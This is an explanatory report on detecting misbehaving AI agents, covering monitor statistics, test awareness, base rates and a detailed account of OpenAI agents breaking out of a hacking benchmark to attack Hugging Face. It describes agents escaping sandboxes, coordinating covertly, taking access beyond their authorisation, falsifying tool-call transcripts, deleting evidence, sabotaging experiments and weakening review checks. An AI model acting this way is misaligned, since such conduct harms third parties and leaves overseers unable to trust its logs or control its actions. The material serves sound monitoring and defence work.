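When behavior varies this much, a difference between two conditions may be due to chance. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2 percent of runs under one condition and 10 percent under another. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of runs under each condition uses 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second:

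runs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.02)² ≈ 134

A slightly more exact calculation gives 138, so the test needs about 140 runs per condition, or 280 in all. Twenty runs would reveal very little, because an agent that misbehaves 10 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of behaving perfectly in all 20.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. About ten per condition would be enough to distinguish rates of 87 and 9 percent, as in the late version of o3. Distinguishing the early version's rates of 40 and 24 percent would take about 130. Højmark and colleagues used about 300.

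Running 140 reruns would take too long for a live check. AgentSentry normally relies on one result for each version of the step. Suppose a method like AttriGuard blocks any call that fails to reappear, and a harmless call reappears in 95 percent of reruns. In a job with 18 calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60 percent. Rerunning each step three times and blocking a call only if it disappeared at least twice would lower the chance to about 12 percent. That would triple the number of reruns, and the calculation assumes that they are independent.

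He and colleagues encountered this problem with Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can take up to 18 calls. The model's calls varied between the original run and the rerun even without an attack, so AttriGuard blocked some legitimate calls and task completion fell by roughly 20 percent. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it, as Mehta and Bjarnason's group found with other agents.

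### When a model suspects a test

If the company reruns the agent during live operation, it must avoid paying Priya twice. AgentSentry prevents this by reusing the tool results it already has and never carrying out the calls the agent proposes during a rerun. This limits each rerun to the agent's next step, because any new call would need a new result. To learn what the agent would do afterward, the company needs a simulated bank and directory, and the agent may notice that they aren't real.

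If the agent recognizes the test, the researchers have changed both the input and the agent's belief that its actions have consequences. Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognize even a simple test of loyalty. When they stated the grader's preference in the prompt, one model decided to side with users because it thought the graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test, and wrote its code in the users' preferred style. This is one reason they put beliefs about the grader's preference into training documents instead, though they warn that more capable models may notice that too.

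In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs (58 percent) and in four of the other eight (50 percent). With so few runs, that difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test had any effect on sabotage. The model that sabotaged most also suspected a test most often, so Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that both the sabotage and the suspicion came from recognizing the scenario as artificial.

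Sorting runs by what a model writes can also miss suspicions it does not write down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8 in which monitoring the model's activations revealed signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

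## What raised the alarm in real incidents

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests in which researchers chose the attacks and knew where to look for them. Real incidents also show what people do when an alarm goes off. The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Both companies and outside investigators have published detailed accounts of it.

### From a hacking test to a break-in

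OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to obtain a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to see what the models were capable of, and relied on isolation instead. The agents had no direct internet connection and weren't supposed to contact one another. But they could download software from an internal package server, and many used the same credentials to do so.

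According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents given these tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. The unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

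Agents had begun exchanging messages well before this test. In May, an agent in a training run was missing a file and left a note on the package server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the server.

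Their traffic overloaded the server on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and set up a new message board that day. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and shared them on the board.

Early on July 11, agents extracted some secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers. By the afternoon they were running their own commands there, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of servers. They copied private data and source code until Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

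Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. On July 20, while investigating an alert on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because the intruder had used them. That was how the companies discovered they were investigating the same incident, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

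People had noticed parts of this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes none |
| June 27 | OpenAI's security tool reported a port sweep | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after the package server failed | Staff found that agents had taken over the server, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
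| July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face's software connected several warning signs | Staff shut the agents out, after a delay |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security tool reported unusual identity activity | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and stopped the test |

### Alerts that responders explained away

Conventional monitoring detected signs of agent misbehavior in this record. OpenAI's tool reported a port sweep the day after agents took over the package server and two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A port sweep is an attempt to find out which channels on a network's computers accept connections, and it is one of the most familiar signs of an intruder.

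The responders traced the sweep to the right test. They also found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons, but the agents were taking a hacking test, where port sweeps are expected. The responders already knew the agents were hacking, so the alert may have seemed to add nothing. Because harmless runs of the test also contain port sweeps and stolen passwords, the total variation distance between harmless and harmful runs is small for these features, even though they would expose an intruder in an ordinary office.

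The sweep's destination would have been more informative. Each agent's task was to attack one target program, so sweeping the research network was out of bounds, even if it might be normal for a hacker. A monitor with a list of permitted targets could have flagged the sweep as a violation without determining whether hacking was suspicious.

The July 5 alert depended on the agents causing enough traffic to create an outage. This time the responders found unauthorized changes to the server, including an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had approved. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had exploited and reported it to the server's developer.

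That was a good response to a flaw in a server, but it did little about agents looking for such flaws. When OpenAI restarted the tests, the agents soon found another flaw. The responders had discovered the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says its incident response leaders still didn't know about it or understand its importance in early July. The company now concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

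OpenAI's account mentions no alert between July 5 and July 19, which includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. In that respect, the vendors' claim holds up better. The agents sent most of their messages by creating directories on the package server and using the directory names as text, which needed no more access than installing software. This would have looked like agents using the server they were supposed to use in the records of a tool that logged only permissions and destinations.

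The July 19 alert came from another series of actions, in which agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. At first, OpenAI had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. Responders again traced the activity to ExploitGym, and this time they began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm.

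IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends that companies decide in advance which unexpected behaviors, such as scanning a network or trying to bypass a control, count as incidents, and that they compare activity across agents' runs. Both measures address what went wrong on June 27, when whoever was on call had to decide whether the behavior was an incident.

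### How Hugging Face noticed

To Hugging Face, the agents were ordinary outside intruders, and it could monitor only the behavior of its own servers. A server that processes datasets does a limited range of work, like the sendmail program that Forrest and colleagues profiled, so it should be easier to baseline than an agent taking a hacking test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system in which a language model separates real threats from daily noise in security signals. Correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. This fits an account by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem. Writing for the security training organization SANS, he says each early probe was too weak a signal to escalate on its own.

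Combining weak signals also worked well in Canale's simulated office. But Hugging Face hasn't compared its system with a simpler rule, such as counting how many different warnings a server sets off in an hour, so it is unclear how much the language model added.

The alarm was also slow to reach anyone. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, explains that the system connected the signals correctly but didn't raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team. Most of the break-in took place over a weekend, as did all three of OpenAI's alerts, when agents keep running but security teams are often off work. Hugging Face says a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day.

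About 58 hours passed between the agents' first success against a Hugging Face server and the last action investigators recovered. An opinion article in CyberScoop concludes that detection worked, but too late to prevent the loss. However, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected with the hacking benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's summary of its investigation (reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

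The agents left other signs that a conventional tool could have detected. They used a stolen key to add 181 machines to Hugging Face's private network. OpenNMS (2026), which sells network monitoring software and had no part in the incident, points out that a jump like this is easy to detect, but only if somebody has set up an alarm for it. Otherwise the software just adds the new machines to its inventory. OpenNMS offers no evidence about which alarms Hugging Face had set.

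Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
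| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

A detector that measured only volume would have had its best chance of raising an alarm on July 11. The July 9 burst happened mostly on other companies' machines, where Hugging Face couldn't see it. According to Hatagale, only 56 actions, or 0.3 percent of the total, removed data. Most of the others accomplished nothing, which made the few that mattered hard to find.

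Hatagale suggests replaying the recovered actions through a detector to see which action first triggers an alarm, and whether the company's normal work triggers one too. This would be a better test than most of the benchmarks described earlier, because the attack is real and nobody designed it with the detector in mind. But it would still be only one attack, and a detector tuned to it might miss others.

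### What the outside investigators found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. METR's figures of roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack come from this work. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR's investigation found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already discovered how to calculate the flags, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't found its flag in the intended way. The scorer would not have done this, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

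Either way, the agents' goal was still a passing score, so a monitor looking for a change of goal could have missed the attack. It would have been easier to detect by comparing the agents' actions with their instructions, because each agent was told to use one particular flaw in one particular program.

The figures also show that comparison with peers could have worked while few agents had joined the attack. Suppose a tool knew exactly which agents had joined and scored participation the way the earlier examples scored cheating. On the morning of July 11, when about 20 percent of the agents on the message board had joined, an attacker would have scored 2.0 against the others on the board. When participation passed 90 percent, an attacker would have scored about 0.3 and an agent that stayed out about −3.0.

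The result changes if the tool compares each agent with all the agents taking the test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers made up 3.5 percent, and each would have scored 5.3. With a threshold of 2.58, the tool would flag every attacker. Under the narrower comparison, it first misses the attackers and then flags the agents that did nothing wrong.

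A record of where instructions came from would have helped identify some of the agents. Nine of the 30 agents in METR's random sample had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Their instructions came from the message board, which OpenAI had never authorized. But the first agents to probe the package server were responding to tasks that OpenAI itself had set, so such a record would have shown no outside influence.

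OpenAI set limits on METR's investigation. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The messages in May, the activity on July 19 and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards were out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it allowed METR to quote only thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning word for word. Except where it notes otherwise, METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

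METR also had no access to the unreleased model that did most of the hacking, and it didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. The record of which alerts fired and what staff did about them therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and the advisers it engaged.

Some agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, which affects every detector that relies on logs. Agents falsified tool calls this way in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

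Baselines, intent monitors and provenance records are much less useful if the agent can change the trace. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Those logs may differ from the transcripts METR received, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

### A reasoning monitor, in hindsight

OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgment after it knew what the agents had done and what to look for.

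The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it discovered the other agents. Others discussed how to fake a transcript or delete evidence. METR found that they showed no interest in disguising this reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. OpenAI already had a monitor that could read such text, but had used it mostly on the coding agents its staff used and much less on research tests.

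But OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for the present monitor, and a hacking test must produce a lot of reasoning that sounds alarming. Choosing a threshold that catches an already known attack is easy. A fairer test would run the monitor on other ExploitGym runs, including ones where agents hacked only their assigned targets.

METR's work suggests that such a monitor could miss things. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze most of it. The model missed some falsified tool calls, including those of the agent that had started the main message board. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

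In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it sound harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Summarizing an extremely complicated incident, as METR asked the model to do, is harder than flagging a suspicious line, but an operator would want a monitor to get this case right.

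A page to the security team would also have achieved nothing if the team had again decided to let the test continue. OpenAI has changed this too, and now expects staff to pause the activity after a serious alert from the monitor unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change may matter as much as the new monitor. Under this rule, the responders on June 27 would have had to pause the test, because the port sweep was real.

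After the incident, OpenAI also ran something close to a counterfactual probe. It gave models ExploitGym tasks with the system prompt and software that customers use, instead of the simpler test setup. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A comparison like this could have warned OpenAI about the test setup before July, but only if it had measured attacks on infrastructure.

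### Habits that gave the agents away

Hugging Face's responders suspected early on that the intruder wasn't human. The security company Elastic lists the habits they noticed:

- The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds apart.
- It followed skilled moves with malformed or pointless commands.
- It took inefficient routes that a person wouldn't choose, such as breaking into a company's live systems to solve test exercises.
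- It used the names of benchmarks in its searches, which gave away its purpose.
- It filled logs with incoherent text.
- It left encryption keys behind.

The repetition probably arose because parallel copies of the agent lost track of each other's work, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) also lists parallel activity and invented log entries as signs of an AI attacker.

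These habits are nearly the opposite of the "perfect consistency" that The Nexus Guard attributes to agents, and they fit the research on repeated runs better. The erratic behavior was useful evidence for a victim like Hugging Face, because a dataset server does not normally behave that way.

These habits are much less useful to a company that monitors its own agents. An honest agent also repeats commands, makes typing errors and works at inhuman speed. OpenAI's Codex, for example, tried one blocked download after another. In OpenAI's test, every account belonged to an agent, so signs of an agent couldn't distinguish the attackers from the rest. Elastic recommends using these habits as context for other alerts, not as reason enough to block anything.

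These habits can also make an investigation harder. Lee describes logs so full of agents' monologues and scattered benchmark code that Hugging Face couldn't tell some of it from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because that was safer than working out what was real. An attacker who knows about these habits can remove some of them, for example by giving the agents a better shared record of what they've already done.

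### Three shorter cases

In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organizations and broke into a few of them. The agent did most of the work, while people made the main decisions.

The attackers had told the agent that it was helping a security company test its clients' defenses, and they split the job into small steps that looked harmless. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually exposed them, though it published few details about what first raised the alarm. After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent about ten days investigating, closing accounts and notifying victims. Both here and at OpenAI, where the agents really were taking an authorized test, a good explanation for the hacking made it harder to recognize as a threat.

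In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to copy customer records from hundreds of companies that had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce accounts. No agent misbehaved in these thefts. Google's security researchers dated the activity from August 8 to at least August 18, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20.

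The attackers were masqueraders in Anderson's sense, using the credentials of the Drift chatbot. They connected from unfamiliar addresses with unfamiliar software and exported data in bulk, all of which a baseline for Drift's account could have flagged. Yet some victims learned of the theft only from the vendors. Cloudflare, for example, heard about it on August 23, after the attackers had finished. The identity company Okta avoided the theft with a fixed rule that accepted connections only from approved addresses and required no baseline of Drift's normal behavior.

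The third case is the closest to OpenAI's. Researchers at Alibaba were training an agent called ROME when, by their account, a firewall reported a burst of violations from their training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder.

When the firewall alerts kept returning, the researchers compared the alert times with the training records and found that they coincided with the agent's own tool calls. The agent had mined cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, though nobody had asked it to do either. The firewall detected the behavior without any model of the agent's goals, but the team needed the agent's trace to identify the cause.

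OpenAI's responders also started with an ordinary security alert and needed other records to understand it. Alibaba's researchers at first blamed an outsider for what their agent had done, while OpenAI's responders knew in June that their agents were responsible but wrongly thought the behavior acceptable.

### The incidents nobody detected

All of these cases are known because somebody noticed them. An agent that redirected one payment or cheated on a task without being caught would not appear among them. The known incidents may therefore make conventional alerts look better than they are, since those alerts respond best to conspicuous behavior such as port sweeps, overloaded servers and bulk exports. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases either, because the number of undetected incidents is unknown.

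OpenAI's investigation uncovered some earlier activity of a kind that usually stays hidden. On May 26, in an unrelated research run, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there to reach other websites. OpenAI mentions no alert from Hugging Face about it. OpenAI also found that agents had been leaving files on the package server since at least April 20, more than two months before the port sweep.

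## Whether any signal is accurate enough when misbehavior is rare

Even if a company knew its detector's detection rate, it would also need the false alarm rate and the base rate to tell how many of its alerts were worth reading. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are bad, where a session is one run of an agent on one job. When bad sessions are rare, a detector that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert.

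### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the example of a hypothetical office network with a couple of dozen users. Its computers record about 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. For two-thirds of the alarms to be true, the detector would have to catch every intrusion and raise a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000.

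The statistical anomaly detectors in Axelsson's review had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. A detector that learned the system calls of Unix programs came close to the target rate, which fits the earlier evidence that programs are easier to profile than people.

Axelsson expected people to ignore an alarm that was usually wrong. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false.

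A recent experiment supports him. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands one at a time. The experimenters replaced one harmless command in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time overall, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than real employees. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was promoting an automatic replacement for these prompts.

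### Bayes' rule for alerts

Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are true. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate:

share of alerts that are true = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If 100 of a million sessions are bad, a detector with a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate catches 95 of them and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Of its 10,094 alerts, 95 are true, or 0.9 percent. The table shows how the same detector performs at other base rates, and how low its false alarm rate must be for half of its alerts to be true.

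| Bad sessions per million | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | False alarm rate needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 19,000 | 18,050 | 9,810 | 65% | 1.8% |
| 80,000 | 76,000 | 9,200 | 89% | 8.3% |

A higher detection rate hardly helps in the first row. If the detector caught all 100 bad sessions, the share would still be about 1 percent.

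Dividing the true alerts by the false ones gives a version of the rule that is easier to use:

true alerts ÷ false alerts = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (d ÷ f)

The last factor, d ÷ f, is the number by which an alert multiplies the odds that a session is bad. For this detector it is 95. If the odds start at 1 to 9,999, an alert raises them to 95 to 9,999, so the session still has less than a 1% chance of being bad.

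### Cheating is common and hijacking is rare

The 8 percent in the table's last row is the rate at which Gemini 4 Neon cheated in Gray Swan's tests. The 1.9 percent in the middle row comes from real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research lab Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. Many came from a public collection, where 1.9 percent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its own work. In one example, an agent removed the rule requiring someone to review its code, merged the code and then restored the rule.

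The rate of severe cases is uncertain. A single user accounted for almost half of them, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit review rules that agents could break. Transluce also counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, which would make the rate too low.

Nobody has a comparable figure for hijacked agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, describes a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which 95 percent of companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. But the survey can't be used to calculate a base rate per session, because a company with one incident in a million sessions would count toward the 95 percent.

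Tests of how often attacks succeed allow a rough estimate of how many sessions are hijacked. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average against Anthropic's newest models without extra safeguards, and 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer. If one session in 100 contained such an attack, a million sessions would include about nine successful hijacks of the Anthropic models or about 1,900 of GPT-5.6 Sol. For every hijack it caught, the detector in the table would raise more than 1,000 false alerts with the Anthropic models and between five and six with GPT-5.6 Sol.

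The one-in-100 figure is a guess, and real attackers may be better or worse than the testers. But the difference between the models shows that a company can't judge a detector without knowing how easily its own agents can be hijacked. Making an agent harder to hijack also makes each remaining alert more likely to be false, though the company is still better off.

Common cheating and rare hijacking therefore need different detectors. If 1.9 percent of sessions involve cheating, someone who reads 100 random sessions will find about two cases on average. A company can therefore measure the problem from a sample, use an imperfect monitor to find more cases, and then change the model or its instructions. If 100 sessions per million are hijacked, someone would have to read about 10,000 to find one. A hijack detector needs a false alarm rate near 0.01 percent, or some way to handle false alarms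 without a person.

### Why test scores look better

Most published tests contain far more attacks than real work does. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test cases. They calculated that at a base rate of 2 percent, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 would produce 12.2 false alerts for every true one. AlignmentCheck, the monitor that compares actions with the user's request, had an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with an open model, but fewer than 10 percent of its alerts would have been true.

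The share of a detector's alerts that are true also depends on how many of the harmless cases resemble attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only that number, the first detector's share rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) includes an extreme case, a test in which at least 97 percent of alerts were true but 87 percent of the runs were failures. If a detector whose alerts were 97 percent true in that test kept the same detection and false alarm rates while failures fell to 2 percent of runs, only about 9 percent of its alerts would be true.

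Small tests also can't establish that a false alarm rate is low enough. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent harmless sessions, the 95 percent upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3 ÷ n. AgentDojo has 97 harmless tasks, so a detector that raises no false alarms on them could still have a rate of about 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

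*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 because it changes with the share of harmful cases. The paper instead measures how many harmful traces a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10 percent of harmless ones. This makes monitors easier to compare, but a 10 percent false positive rate would produce 100,000 false alerts per million harmless sessions. The monitor that catches the most harmful traces at that rate may not catch the most at 0.01 percent.

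### Anomalies are not the same as attacks

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a broader objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), asking why so few companies used machine learning to detect network intrusions despite so much published research on it. Machine learning was already good at filtering spam and recommending products, which involve finding things that resemble known examples. But an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity, so it works only if those examples cover nearly everything normal.

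Harmless traffic on a real network keeps changing, so a detector can flag unusual traffic, but an analyst still has to find out whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. They also noted that a bad product recommendation does almost no harm, whereas every false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

An anomaly in an agent's behavior isn't necessarily an attack, since new tools also cause anomalies and trigger false alarms. Anomaly detection can also miss agents that cheat often, because cheating is part of their normal behavior.

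The semantic gap is narrower for agents than for network traffic, however, because an agent's trace can include the user's request and the agent's reasoning, while a network packet doesn't record what anyone wanted. A monitor can use the request to explain why a payment looks wrong, although METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that such explanations can be mistaken. Test data is also easier to produce, since a company can run an agent thousands of times with planted attacks, but it is still hard to make those attacks realistic.

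Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to look for a specific kind of attack instead of anything unusual. That is good advice for agents with a narrow job. For example, a rule that checks any payment to an account missing from the staff directory has a clear purpose, and a company can count how often it would interrupt honest work.

### Alerts that coding agents set off

The largest published count of agent-related alerts comes from the security company Intezer. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many organizations, of which about 73,000 (0.43 percent) involved AI tools or agents. Monthly AI-related alerts rose 685 percent between February and June 2026.

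Of these alerts, 94.1 percent were noise, meaning legitimate activity that set off a rule written before agents existed. Another 5.8 percent revealed a security risk but no attack. Only 0.02 percent, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks, and none of the confirmed attacks came from an organization's own agent. Most were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

A single rule at one customer produced 55 percent of all alerts rated "critical" because it wrongly flagged a coding agent's use of a Windows utility as an intruder copying tools between computers. The risky cases included an agent that wrote every password stored on a Mac to a temporary file because it needed one of them.

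How useful these alerts are depends on what the security team counts as bad. If it counts only attacks, one alert in 5,000 is correct. If it also counts dangerous habits, about one in 17 is. No attacker was behind the agent that copied the passwords, but a company would probably still want to know about it.

Intezer sells software that investigates alerts automatically (Intezer, *Alert fatigue is costing you*), so it benefits if companies believe they have too many alerts for people to read. It also sorted the alerts itself. Other companies have noticed the same pattern, though they also sell security products. Sophos found that coding agents set off rules meant for attackers, and CrowdStrike recorded suspicious activity by agents at 2.5 times the rate for people in early 2026, according to Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026).

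Intezer's figures are weak evidence about detectors designed for agents, because older rules produced most of the noise. The figures also leave out attacks that set off no alert, as do the known incidents.

### When a false alarm costs little

Axelsson assumed that a person must look at every alarm. Auto mode, the automatic check in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, instead sends most false alarms back to the agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a language model reviews each risky tool call before it runs. If the model blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. A person becomes involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

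The review starts with a quick check that flags anything doubtful, and then the same model reasons about the flagged calls more carefully. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, adding the second step cut the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But it also raised the share of misses from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

These rates are per tool call. If the calls are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent gives a session with 100 reviewed calls a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A security team could not investigate a third of its sessions, but an agent can easily try another command when a call is wrongly blocked.

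The arrangement is less safe if the agent is determined to do harm, because it can try again after each block. If each attempt has an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or 43 percent. The true figure should be lower because repeated attempts at the same action probably get similar verdicts, but a hijacked agent could vary its wording to make the attempts less alike.

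An outside test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an experiment with 128 scenarios based on routine jobs such as deleting old code branches. Auto mode stopped 27 of 142 dangerous actions (19 percent) and 22 of 111 harmless ones (20 percent), which is no better than chance. The test varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do, so it probably contained many more borderline cases than ordinary work. More than a third of the actions never reached the language model, because auto mode allows some kinds automatically.

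### When combining signals helps

If two detectors make independent mistakes, requiring both to flag a session greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose each has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of the bad sessions and flag 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent, of the harmless ones. With 100 bad sessions in a million, that gives about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones, so about 47 percent of alerts are true, compared with 0.9 percent for one detector alone.

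The improvement depends on the two detectors' false alarms being independent. If the second detector also flags half of the harmless sessions that the first one flagged, about 5,000 false alerts remain and fewer than 2 percent of alerts are true, so the company still can't use them.

Monitors built on the same model may share mistakes, because they learned from the same data and tend to accept the same explanations. A second review by the same model can still remove false alarms if the model reasons more carefully, as it does in auto mode. But auto mode's second stage reviews only what the first stage flagged, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed. When Transluce measured misbehavior, it used an OpenAI model to challenge the severe cases that an Anthropic model had flagged. This should reduce shared mistakes, though both models could still misread a misleading transcript.

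People and models can also miss the same cases. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the testers blocked 143. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. Blocking every command that either flagged would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

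Detectors are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different information. Auto mode scans tool results for planted instructions, but the model that reviews tool calls doesn't receive those results. An attacker has to get past the scanner and then make the agent propose a call that the reviewing model will accept, and the planted text can't influence that model. The drawback is that the reviewing model can't check whether the agent found a detail in a tool result or made it up.

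Asking an agent whether it cheated and reading its reasoning are not fully independent checks, since both rely on the agent's own account. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often failed to admit cheating and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Logs of tool calls and file changes provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account, as long as the agent can't falsify them.

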